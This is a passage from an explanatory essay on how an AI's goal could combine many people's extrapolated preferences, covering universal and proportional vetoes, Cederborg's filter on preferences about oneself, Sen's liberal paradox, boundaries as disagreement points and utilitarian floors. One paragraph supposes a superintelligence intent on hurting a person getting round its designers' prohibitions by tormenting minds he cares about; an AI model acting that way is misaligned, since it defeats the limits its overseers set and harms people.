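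This works only if the hostility is limited. Suppose two people each gain one unit of utility for every unit of cake they get and lose w units for every unit the other gets. If they get a and b extra units, both benefit only if a is greater than wb and b is greater than wa. When a and b are both positive, this is possible only if w is below 1. Cederborg's Bob is a more extreme case, since no amount of cake would make him accept an AI that he considers unethical.

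The commenter doubted that Bob would still feel this way after extrapolation. Bob already lives in a world where heretics go unpunished, and he puts up with trade that benefits them. The idea of heresy might also lose its meaning once everybody knew the truth about the universe.

Cederborg answered that Bob objects to an unethical ruler of the world, and the present world has no such ruler. He added that Bob's view combines common moral ideas. Many people think that some failures of duty make a person unethical whatever else that person does, and many care deeply about who holds power. Even if extrapolation changed most people like Bob, one who didn't change would be enough. Cederborg thought that a method that changed them all would have to rewrite their values in ways they would find horrific.

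The commenter first estimated about a 20% chance that such objections would leave no Pareto improvements, but warned that the figure was not very stable or precise. After further discussion, the commenter accepted that Cederborg's argument held for davidad's baseline and suggested a different baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence, because it exists in the baseline too.

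Cederborg replied by describing a slightly different person, who thinks that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. For this person, the AI's first action would put an unethical ruler in power, so they block every action. A much worse baseline might not help either. Even if everyone were burning in it, the two people with opposed ideas of heresy could block any relief, because for each person, one of the two would object to the rescue.

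Another suggestion was to ignore objections that rest only on other people being better off. Cederborg showed that a deadlock doesn't require hostility. He imagined two followers of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders had once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed. One follower believes that anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to restore the older temple, and the other believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails to do this. Neither wants to harm anyone, and an AI could easily satisfy either of them alone, but between them they would veto every possible AI.

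These examples show that two people would be enough to cause deadlock, but not that such people would exist after extrapolation. The commenter mentioned survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and probably few of these people would hold to it on reflection. But a veto for every person avoids deadlock only if almost none of 8 billion people would hold to it, and nothing known about extrapolation justifies that much confidence.

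How bad a deadlock would be depends on what happens without the AI. If the world would otherwise go on much as it is, a deadlock deprives people of the benefits the AI could have brought but doesn't otherwise harm them. If someone else would launch a dangerous AI, a single objection could lead to everyone's death.

### A vote for the project's contributors

Yudkowsky proposes a much more limited veto, held by the people who contribute to building the AI. It addresses a worry, described on Arbital, that perhaps 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would support a world where people could own and hurt artificial beings, as long as they were among the owners. They might want this so much that a minority could not stop them even under the parliamentary model. The contributors would then have given humanity the power to do something the contributors themselves found horrific.

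The check works as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition. It removes any concern people have about the coming check, so that the check doesn't influence the result.
2. The AI extrapolates the contributors' combined volition, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors may accept or reject the first result, but may not change it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power.
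4. The contributors accept or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and the designers reconsider or follow a course agreed in advance.

Before the contributors vote, the AI also removes their strategic motives, so that they judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow. They cannot reject it because they would prefer the second or would like to redesign the project. This should stop them from holding out for something better. But the AI would have to separate their horror at a result from their preference for the alternatives, and people's standards for what is intolerable often depend on what else is possible.

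Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the second extrapolation, because people who think it acceptable to ignore others when they have the power cannot consistently complain when the contributors leave that part of them out. He also argues that fairness doesn't require the contributors to run a machine they would regret building.

This check is far more decisive than a universal veto because one dissenter cannot stop the AI, but it protects far fewer people. If Chloe were not a contributor, she could not block R and would be protected only if the contributors found her loss too horrible to allow. The contributors may also disagree, so the designers still need a rule for combining their volitions.

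Weighting the vote by contribution gives funders and researchers a power that other people lack. One reader of the article thought that even the equal weights in the main extrapolation were not an obvious way to avoid conflict, since they would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. The reader suggested that it would be more natural to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to oppose the project. Giving every person a veto, with the status quo as the disagreement point, would do this if at least one plan could avoid being vetoed.

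### How the veto differs from a sum

A universal veto doesn't choose between the plans it allows, so the three tests apply to the veto combined with a second rule. One such combination, which picks the plan with the highest plain sum among those that leave nobody below S, has already passed all three. Combinations with almost any other second rule also pass if the range of possible plans is wide enough.

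Like the Pareto-only ranking, the veto lets everyone agree to a coin toss between two plans that each hurt somebody. The AI may then choose the toss even though it would have to reject either plan on its own, which violates the independence axiom. The AI must also treat consent to the toss as binding, or it could never carry out the result.

If people can easily compensate each other, a veto rule differs much less from adding up utilities. Once Ana and Ben had paid Chloe to accept R, the AI would carry out the same plan as a utilitarian AI, but with the benefits divided differently.

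The veto also applies whatever people's reasons for objecting. A person who resents a stranger's good fortune can block a plan, just as Chloe can block one that would damage her own life. Some proposals therefore give people a narrower veto.

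## A veto over preferences about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests giving people a veto over certain preferences instead of over the AI's plans. He explains it from the point of view of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. If somebody has a preference about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

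1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everyone whose volition the AI extrapolates. Cederborg adds it to the parliamentary version of CEV, but designers could apply it before any method of combining preferences, including adding them up.

### Filtering preferences instead of blocking plans

Suppose that in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, 3 units of Ana's utility from R and 2 of Ben's come from pleasure at seeing Chloe lose. Chloe would not approve of counting that pleasure, so the total for R falls from 14 to 9, and Q wins the plain sum with 11. But if Ana and Ben like R only for what it does for them, the rule changes nothing and Chloe still ends up at −4. A universal veto would let her block R in both cases.

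The narrower veto avoids deadlock. Bob's demand that the AI punish Dave is a preference about Dave, so the AI ignores it, and Bob can't stop the AI by objecting. The two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who want the same stones for different temples have no preferences about each other. The AI weighs their wishes like any others, and neither person can block the result. One of them may then get an AI that he considers worse than none. Cederborg accepts this because protecting everything that everyone cares about would lead to contradictions.

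### What happens to the hostile bargainer

Under the random-dictator baseline, the fanatics' delegates won concessions because each vote for the greatest punishment seemed to carry a chance of bringing it about. Cederborg's rule removes the wish to punish heretics from the preferences those delegates represent. They then have no reason to vote for punishment, so the heretics don't need to make concessions to them.

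In the earlier example of 99 ordinary people and one hostile person, the hostile person's share of all resources under Nash's rule rose from 2% to 100% as hell got worse. With the filter, the hostile person, if made dictator, would just take the resources for harmless purposes, so each ordinary person's fallback is 0.99 and the hostile person's is worth 1% of the resources. The only division that leaves nobody below their fallback gives the hostile person 1%, however bad hell would be.

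The filter works only against people who want the harm itself. Suppose the hundredth person instead wants to run an enormous experiment that would put everyone else through hell as a side effect, and doesn't care about them. This is a preference about an experiment, so it passes the filter. If the utilities are the same as before, this person gets the same share, which again grows as hell gets worse.

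### Why it is necessary but not sufficient

Cederborg thinks that if a superintelligence has the goal of hurting Steve, no later safeguard will reliably protect him. Even if its designers forbid it to touch, influence or observe Steve, it could still create minds that he would care about and torment them without his knowledge. The designers could close that gap, but a machine cleverer than they are would find others. Cederborg concludes that the protection must apply when the AI adopts preferences about Steve.

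In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can offer this protection. His example is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer him to stop liking it, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that gives him meaningful influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg therefore counts his modified design as a different kind of AI from CEV. The distinction is partly a matter of labels, since his design still extrapolates everyone's volition and combines the results, but it would treat Dave differently from CEV.

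The rule is not sufficient because it controls which wishes shape the AI's goal, but not what the AI does to achieve it. The AI might still hurt Steve as a side effect, as the experiment does. Cederborg compares the rule to another necessary condition, that a fanatic who wants most people to suffer should reject the design. A design he accepts is certainly bad, but he would also reject one that torments everybody, fanatics included. Designers can use such a condition to discard proposals, but not to show that a proposal is safe.

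### Whose idea of well-being?

Cederborg believes that almost any common-sense reading of his terms would stop the worst punishments. Milder cases depend much more on the reading. For example, a devout mother may want her son to grow up in her faith because she believes it will save his soul. If her sincere belief is enough for this to count as concern for his well-being, then an inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls also counts as concerned for theirs. If the wish has to fit the son's own idea of his well-being, the first condition adds little to the second. The designers could choose a theory of well-being themselves, but they would then be deciding for everyone whether faith is good for people.

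Asking whether the son would approve may not help if he is an infant. He might approve on reflection if he grew up in the faith but object if he grew up outside it, and his upbringing is what is in dispute.

Since either condition is enough, concern for Steve counts even if he rejects it. Suppose he gains 5 from climbing a dangerous mountain, and each of 99 people who worry about him gains 0.1 if he stays at home. Adding up these gains favours keeping him at home, by 9.9 to 5. Dave would lose his protection in the same way if his neighbours came to think cracking his knuckles was bad for him.

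Extrapolation weakens the case for such paternalism. Steve's extrapolated volition accounts for the risk, so if he still rejects other people's concern, they disagree with him about how he should live, not about the facts. It would be better to require his approval for every preference about him and keep the first condition for people whose approval the AI cannot determine, such as infants.

### Which preferences are about Steve?

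If someone wishes that nobody practised polygamy, an AI could split this into a separate wish about each person and ignore the wishes about people who object. Other wishes are harder to split. Someone who wants to live in a village where everyone keeps the Sabbath may get nothing from a village where nine people out of ten do. If the AI treats this as a wish about the neighbours, any one of them can veto it. If it treats it as a wish about the village, a fanatic who wants heretics punished can avoid their veto in the same way, by wishing for a universe that contains no unpunished heresy.

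Envy is easier to handle when it is plainly about someone else. In the earlier example of ten people and 20 cakes, one person resented each cake someone else got as much as the recipient enjoyed it, and consented to a plan that gave them 11 cakes. If the AI ignores the resentment, everyone can have two. Counting the resentment, that person is then 16 units worse off than if nobody had any cakes, and a universal veto would have let them refuse. But envy can also concern one's own rank. A surgeon who wants to be the best paid in the city has a preference about herself, but she also wants every other surgeon to earn less than she does.

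The filter also excludes some respectable wishes. A victim may want an attacker to go to prison because he deserves it. That wish doesn't come from concern for the attacker, and he may not approve of it. The AI would ignore the wish for retribution, even if nearly everyone shared it, but it could still imprison him to protect others, since their wish not to be attacked is about themselves.

The rule protects only individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates. If most people wanted to own and hurt artificial minds outside that group, those minds would have no say. Steve's wish that nobody hurt them would count, but only as one preference among many. If the rule also covered minds that do not exist yet, whoever designs a mind could make it approve of its own mistreatment. The AI's choices also determine which future people will exist, so it can't get their approval before choosing. The AI's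 designers would have to protect artificial minds and future people with fixed standards of treatment instead.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen found a more general conflict between personal rights and unanimity in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970). He started from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. For instance, he thought society should let you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority cares which you choose.

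His best-known example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Reader A is a prude, and reader B enjoys the book and would enjoy A's discomfort even more. The possible outcomes are that A reads it, B reads it, or nobody does.

| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| B | A reads it | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

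A would rather read the book than expose B to its influence. B would rather A read it, but would sooner read it than have it unread. Compare the options in pairs:

- If the choice is between A reading it and nobody reading it, only A's reading is at stake. A should decide, and prefers that nobody read it.
- If the choice is between B reading it and nobody reading it, B should decide, and prefers to read it.
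- If the choice is between A reading it and B reading it, both prefer that A read it.

So nobody reading is better than A reading, which is better than B reading, which is better than nobody reading. Whichever option an AI picks, it overrides either somebody's personal choice or a preference that both people share.

Sen proved that this is a general problem. Suppose a rule must work whatever preferences people have, follow every unanimous strict preference, and give at least two people control over one personal matter each, meaning a pair of options that the rule ranks by that person's preference. No such rule can always find an option that isn't worse than another. These rights are very weak, since each person needs control over only one pair.

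Cederborg's rule would ignore each person's preferences about the other's reading, provided that A's disapproval doesn't count as concern for B. That leaves A's wish not to read the book and B's wish to read it, so B gets the book. But both of them would prefer A to read it. The AI protects their personal choices by taking an option that both consider worse than another, which was AlexMennen's objection to rules other than a weighted sum.

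### Waivers, contracts and permitted actions

Suzumura, an economist who worked on the paradox for decades, describes two broad responses. Some early critics denied that the result mattered or looked for a way to avoid it. Others followed a remark by the philosopher Robert Nozick and redefined rights.

Allan Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* calls such rights alienable. Under Gibbard's rule, people waive a right if using it, given other people's rights and unanimous preferences, would lead to an outcome they like no better than the one they rejected. If A uses the right not to read, B can respond by reading the book, which A likes even less than reading it, so A waives the right. B loses nothing by keeping the right to read, because B's worst outcome is that nobody reads. The remaining ranking puts A reading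 first, B reading second and nobody reading last, so A reads the book.

A voluntary contract can lead to the same result. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought Sen's argument was bad. It is hard to see what is illiberal about A agreeing to read the book on condition that B doesn't, though Sen had claimed that unanimity endorses an illiberal outcome. Both are still tempted to break the agreement, A by skipping the reading and B by finding another copy. Somebody would have to monitor what they read in private. A superintelligence could easily do this, but a liberal might dislike the monitoring more than either outcome.

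A more fundamental response is to redefine rights. Suppose Dora wants to wear the same colour as Emil, Emil wants to wear a different colour from Dora, and each owns a white shirt and a blue one. If both are wearing white, Emil prefers to switch to blue. Dora then prefers to switch to blue too, after which Emil prefers to switch back to white, and then so does Dora. If each person's preference decides between outcomes that differ only in that person's shirt, every outcome is worse than another, even without the unanimity rule. Yet in real life each of them chooses a shirt, and nobody's rights are violated.

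Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right in this way. They propose describing rights as a game in which each person has certain permitted actions and the result depends on what everyone does. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* explains why this removes the contradiction. If several people each had a right to rank the outcomes, each would have to be a dictator, but any number of people can each choose among their own actions.

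The outcome may still be one that nobody wants. If A and B each have a copy of the book, A leaves it unread and B reads it, although both would prefer the reverse. This approach also requires the designers of a superintelligence to leave some decisions to people, since people can't exercise a right to act if the machine has already arranged the result.

### Which would extrapolated volitions choose?

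If A and B keep these preferences after reflection, they would choose the waiver or the contract, since both prefer A reading to B reading. Cederborg's second condition could allow this, because A could approve of counting B's wish that A read the book if B approves of counting A's wish that B not read it. But he doesn't specify whether people may trade approval. If they may, someone who badly needs resources could sell approval of a wish to humiliate them. Such a sale is less dangerous than bargaining with the fanatics, because the buyer can't threaten to do something worse if the seller refuses. It may still be a bad bargain for someone whose fallback is very low.

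But A and B may not keep these preferences after reflection. A might lose interest in B's reading after seeing how much of the objection was distaste for B, as with the campaigner against green shoes. Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. In 1976 he added that people can have a preference about someone else's life and still not want it to count. If either A or B takes this view, the shared preference no longer binds the group, and the cycle disappears. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, again connected the paradox to how people form preferences when their lives affect one another, and to what "preference" and "unanimity" should mean.

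An extrapolated person asked which preferences should count might therefore voluntarily accept something close to Cederborg's rule. Fanatics presumably would not, which is why he wants the rule in place before the bargaining starts. Describing people's preferences more subtly doesn't always avoid the conflict between rights and unanimity either. The philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who understand the same events differently, and according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the conflict can still occur.

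### Boundaries as a disagreement point

Personal rights could also determine what happens if people fail to agree. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that bargaining theory has no standard way to choose a disagreement point and that boundaries could supply one. He uses "boundary" to mean something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border.

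Critch's argument starts from a problem Nash saw in 1953. A fallback is useful in a negotiation only if the other side can't change it during the talks. Going home, for example, is a stable fallback only if the other side will leave you alone there. To find the fallbacks, Critch would ask whether a physical barrier already protects each party, and if not, whether a social convention does. Failing that, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which of them they would be.

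The effect can be large. In the earlier example, Emil could cooperate with Dora, please himself or sabotage her, and Nash's threat game gave him $105 and her $15. If sabotage would cross Dora's boundary, his fallback is to please himself, which is worth $40 to him and nothing to her. Cooperation produces $120 in total, $80 more than that fallback. Splitting the extra $80 equally adds $40 to each person's fallback, so Emil gets $80 and Dora gets $40. Emil still gets more because he could get $40 without cooperating, but he no longer gains from being able to hurt her.

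Cederborg replied that billions of people would not all agree to such boundaries, even if they did not know who they would be. The two people with opposed ideas of heresy, for example, would each reject any baseline that leaves the other in peace. Ignorance would change their answer only if it also changed their moral views. The boundaries therefore cannot be derived from unanimous consent, but designers could still impose them, just as laws against assault apply even to people who do not consent.

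It also has to be decided which boundaries count. Skin is a fairly clear case, but a fence protects whatever its owner has, including the 27 fur coats in Rae's example. If the fallback includes all existing property, it favours the wealthy as the status quo does. Nobody has a boundary around the distant galaxies that a superintelligence might use, so boundaries alone can't divide them. A commenter on Critch's post added that the boundaries may be negotiable too. If talks fail, the parties might cross one boundary and bargain again from a less comfortable one, repeating this as they move towards open conflict.

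### Is it the filter or the veto that helps?

Utilitarians can also refuse to count malevolent preferences. Harsanyi did so in his later work, excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. He still included malicious people in the moral community and excluded only the malicious part of their personality.

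This filter works as well in a sum as in a bargain. In the earlier example of 99 people who torment one person, the torment raised the plain sum by 9. Once the AI ignores their malicious pleasure, the torment lowers the sum by 90. Protection against hostile preferences is therefore no reason to choose bargaining or vetoes over utilitarianism. A filtered sum passes the inputs test but is otherwise a utilitarian sum.

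The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and objected to counting any preferences about what other people should have, even kind ones. Cederborg's first condition allows kind preferences, which favours popular people. If each of Steve's nine friends gains 0.2 for every unit that Steve gains, a unit for Steve adds 2.8 to the sum, while a unit for someone without friends adds 1.

Steve's power to approve or refuse matters when a preference is neither malicious nor kind. Nobody wishes Dave any harm, so Harsanyi's filter wouldn't stop the others from changing him, but Dave's refusal would. The power also lets people approve wishes that an outsider might mistake for malice. A boxer, for example, may want an opponent who is trying hard to knock him out. Cederborg's rule lets the boxer decide whether the opponent's wish is acceptable, whereas Harsanyi's leaves that judgment to somebody else.

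Neither version protects Chloe if Ana and Ben want R for their own sakes, because they bear her no malice and have no preferences about her that she could veto.

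## Vetoes in proportion to numbers, and limits on individual harm

A veto over whole plans would protect Chloe from R even if Ana and Ben bear her no ill will, but if billions of people each had a veto, they could block every plan. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed vetoes in proportion to numbers, so that a tenth of the people can block about a tenth of the options. Another way to protect individuals is to keep adding up utilities but limit how much anyone may lose.

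### Moulin's rule

With n people and m options, a group of k people can block ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1 options, where ⌈mk/n⌉ is mk/n rounded up to a whole number. For 100 people and 10 options, this gives the following numbers.

| Size of group | 10 | 11 | 21 | 51 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options it can block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Without the subtraction, ten groups of ten people could each block a different option and leave nothing.

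A group can block an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options to it and the group has enough vetoes to block everything outside that set. So 11 people can block an option if they all rank the other nine above it, and 51 people can block one if they all prefer the same five options to it. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block.

*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger veto that doesn't require a group to agree on one set of options they all prefer to the one they block. This veto can rule out every option. If one person ranks three options as XYZ and another ranks them as ZYX, each blocks their own last choice, and together they block Y because each prefers something else to it.

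Moulin proved that his own core is never empty. The proof is simplest when there are m options and m − 1 people, so that a group of k people can block exactly k options. Suppose people take turns striking out the remaining option they like least, until one is left. If a group of k could block that survivor, all its members would prefer the same m − k options to it, leaving only k options outside that preferred set, including the survivor. But each member struck out a different option that they liked less than the survivor. Those k options and the survivor make at least k + 1 options outside the preferred set, which is a contradiction. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) explains how Moulin handled other numbers of people and options by making several copies of each.

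Ana, Ben and Chloe have four options, so each can strike out one. Chloe strikes out R. Q survives if Ana goes before Ben, and P survives if Ben goes first. The core contains only P and Q, so the AI needs a second rule to choose between them.

### Compared with a veto for everyone

The proportional veto can't cause deadlock. The two followers of ancient Egyptian religion would each want to veto any AI that failed to restore their temple, but together they could block only one in every four billion options. The rule also needs no disagreement point, because it treats the status quo as another option.

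Hostile people gain little from a proportional veto. Suppose 1% of people want hell for the rest. The other 99% can block any version of hell if they all prefer the same set of just over 1% of the options to it. They don't have to concede anything to the hostile group, and making hell worse gives that group no more power, because the rule uses only rankings.

A proportional veto also prevents persecution in Cederborg's example, where a 51% majority would mildly enjoy persecuting everyone else. With three plans and 100 people, each side can block one plan. The minority blocks the plan that includes persecution and the majority blocks the minority's plan, which leaves the majority's plan without persecution.

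But small groups lose nearly all their protection. Among eight billion people choosing from ten options, a group needs more than 800 million members to block anything. With a million options, it needs more than 8,000. One person can block something only if there are more than eight billion options, and then only about one of every eight billion options, so Chloe could almost never block R if it hurt only her.

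No rule of this type can do much better for minorities. Ianovski and Kondratev report Moulin's proof that if a rule gives groups of equal size equal power and never has an empty core, its core must include the whole proportional veto core. Giving small groups more power therefore brings back the risk that every option is blocked.

The rule can also select something that everyone dislikes. Suppose 100 people have 101 options. Each person loathes a different option, ranks the one remaining option, C, second to last, and is happy with everything else. Each person blocks the option they loathe, so only C survives, although each of the other options would have made 99 people happy. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) note this kind of failure and propose that nobody may help block an option they find acceptable.

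One way to measure the loss in total welfare is to represent people and options as points in space and treat an option as worse for a person the farther it is from them. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, cites a proof that with m options, the total distance from everyone to an option in the proportional veto core can be up to 2m − 1 times the lowest possible total. That is 19 times for ten options, whereas the best rule that uses only rankings and no randomness never exceeds 3 times.

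A variant that reaches 3 gives each option a weight equal to its share of first-place votes, and a group needs to prefer options with enough total weight. This shifts power from minorities to majorities. It can also declare a tie between two options even when everyone prefers one to the other. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny equal weight to every option.

### How to count the options

The proportional veto depends on the number of options, so it also depends on how the AI lists them. If the AI leaves out S, which nobody would choose, three people face three options and none of them can block anything alone, so Chloe loses her veto over R.

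Listing an option twice can do more damage. Suppose the AI lists S, P, Q and two versions of R that everyone considers equally good. Chloe can still block only one option, and she must prefer all four others to it. She prefers only three to either version of R, so she can't block R. Ana and Ben can now block three options together. They both prefer the two versions of R to P and to Q, so they block P and Q. Only the two versions of R remain, although nobody's preferences have changed.

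The rule therefore passes the fixed-weights test, but for a bad reason, which is that its choice can change when a plan appears twice in the list. Except in ties, this can't happen with a weighted sum.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures shares of the options by volume instead of counting them. Each option is a policy, which specifies how likely an AI is to take each action in each situation. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the AI will be in each situation and take each action there. The possible points fill a solid shape, and each person's utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line through it. A group with 30% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 70% of the volume to it, apart from a small margin that ensures some policy always remains unblocked.

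To find an acceptable policy, people take turns cutting off the part of the remaining shape that they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The AI then picks the policy with the highest total utility from what is left. Alamdari and colleagues show that a computer can do this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Using volumes solves the problem of listing the same policy twice, since both copies are the same point, but not the problem of listing the same action twice. Suppose an AI has one decision, between actions A and B, and a policy is the probability of choosing A. One person wants A and another wants B. Each cuts off the half of the policies they like less, which leaves the policy of choosing A half the time. If the designers list B as two separate actions with identical effects, policies that usually choose B take up more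 of the volume, and the same procedure leads to choosing A only 29% of the time.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply the idea to an infinite set of possible written statements. They give each statement a weight, such as the probability that a language model would produce it. If a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insults. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights must be broadly acceptable to the people concerned. If the method were applied to a superintelligence's plans, the choice of weights would largely determine who can block what, much as the choice of disagreement point does in bargaining.

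They also consider weighting each option by the total utility people get from it, after scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1. This makes popular options harder to block. But the scaling brings back the problem of comparing different people's utilities, which rankings had avoided.

To find a suitable statement, the method draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random person and removes the statement that person likes least, until one statement remains. The necessary sample size depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the population. However, at an accuracy of 1%, groups smaller than 1% of the population have no guaranteed protection.

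### Making everyone reasonably satisfied

Alamdari and colleagues also examine a rule closer to protecting the worst-off person. For each person, it calculates the share of all possible policies that they like no better than the chosen one, and it makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible. They prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The policy at the shape's centre of mass achieves this, whatever people want. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because many people may each want a different action in the same situation.

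They tested this rule on simulated agents who disagreed about which of five warehouses an inspector should monitor. The table gives the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' utilities. Each agent's utility runs from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best, and a higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
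|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Highest average rank (Borda) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest guaranteed share | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum did badly with five agents largely because of how the experiment scaled penalties. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor. The first two rules used the scaled penalties, but the measures of success removed the factor. The result is therefore not evidence against summing comparable utilities. The experiment did not test the proportional veto.

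### Adding up utilities with a floor for each person

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the utilitarian sum but give each person a floor. They study an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options, and compare it with one that decides by coin toss. The AI's "impact" is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the options. Each number is how much more of that feature the AI's choices produce, on average, than coin tosses would.

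Suppose an AI decides which of two patients receives a kidney, and one patient would always live ten years longer than the other. If the AI picks that patient 90% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a coin toss, its impact on years of life is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A person's welfare is the sum of the AI's impacts on features such as years of life, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. Welfare is 0 if the AI tosses a coin and negative if its choices are worse than a coin toss by the person's own standards.

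The possible impacts form a convex set, so the AI can maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare while keeping each person above a floor. Designers can also set a floor for a group's average welfare, though this doesn't protect every member. The method resembles the rule that picks the plan with the highest total welfare among those that leave nobody below the status quo, except that the designers choose the floor and apply it to averages.

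In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, with lotteries allowed and a floor only for Chloe, the AI would choose as follows.

| Floor for Chloe | Chance of R | Chance of Q | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100% | 0% | 14 |
| −2 | 67% | 33% | 13 |
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 12 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 11 |

Raising the floor by one unit lowers total utility by half a unit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. In this example, Chloe's weight rises from 1 to 1.5. That makes Q and R equally good, and the floor determines the odds between them. With a floor of 0, there is still a one-third chance that R happens and Chloe ends up at −4. Similarly, Wojtowicz and colleagues' AI may decide some questions very badly for a person if it makes up for this on others.

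A floor at 0 can always be met, because an AI that tosses coins meets it. But if one person's preferences are exactly the opposite of everyone else's, the AI can do no better than tossing coins, because any gain for the others is a loss for that person. Letting each person lose up to 5% of the most they could have gained helps only slightly, since the others then get at most 5% of what they could have gained.

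Wojtowicz and colleagues offer two further constraints that could limit this power. One assumes that people accept a personal loss if it brings a large enough gain for society. The other limits how much accommodating one person can lower everyone else's average welfare, which gives less weight to people whose wishes would do more to reduce it.

They tried floors on four sets of human choices:

- In the kidney data, people each made about 400 choices between patients with different needs and prospects.
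- In the food data, 19 people involved in a food charity each made 45 choices about where to send donations.
- The trolley data came from Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and included people who gave between 100 and 500 answers.
- In the language-model data, 2,387 people each compared at least 20 pairs of responses.

On the language-model responses, the plain sum left some people worse off than coin tossing would have. So did reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model on people's choices between responses. With floors, nobody fell below the limit, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot this loss but don't give a figure for it, and they trace it to a few people whose floors restricted the AI. Their theorem also implies that each further rise in the floors lowers average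 welfare by at least as much as the last.

The people who answered the kidney and trolley questions were not the patients or pedestrians, so "harm" to them means a decision they disapprove of, not an injury. The floors protect them only from such decisions.

The same work shows that if people always choose the option they prefer and the same people label every question, RLHF has the same average impact as the random-dictator baseline, which lets a randomly chosen person decide each question. In theory, this can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a few people care intensely and most people weakly want the opposite. That pattern did not occur in the four datasets.

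### Vetoes and sums on human preferences

Dong and colleagues compared vetoes with other rules on four sources of human preferences and 600 artificial elections. Their rules pick out the options society should find acceptable, rather than a single option. Their basic veto rule is Moulin's, with the condition that people can't help block options they approve of.

This veto allowed many unpopular options. In 52 of 319 cases about AI responses to ethical questions, and in all 60 cases about kidney patients, it allowed at least one option that fewer than half of the people approved of. In the typical kidney case, only 8% approved of the least popular option it allowed.

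Requiring majority approval caused the opposite problem. In 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, it accepted options that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. A utilitarian rule, which accepts an option if its average utility is above people's average approval threshold, did so in 12 AI cases and 27 kidney cases.

A sum that ignores gains did better. For each option, it adds up how far the option falls below each person's threshold, then picks the options with the smallest total. On the human data it never chose an option that a minority could have blocked, though it did in 18 of the 600 artificial elections. Adding up shortfalls can therefore protect minorities well, but it requires comparable utilities and a threshold for each person.

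Dong and colleagues recommend a rule under which a group's veto power grows faster than its share of the population. Ten people out of 100 can block about 11% of the options, and 40 can block about 67%. The rule never accepts an option without majority approval, and it avoided both kinds of failure in every dataset. However, it may accept no options, which is tolerable when the goal is to list acceptable options but not when an AI has to act.

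Chooi and colleagues tested vetoes on political statements, using a language model to play 100 voters. They measured the chosen statement's distance from the proportional veto core by the share of voters one would have to ignore before no group could block it. On abortion, that share averaged 0.08% for the veto method. It was 8.7% for choosing the statement with the most first-place votes, which was worse than picking at random. When all the voters were conservative, the share was 28% for a language model that knew only the topic.

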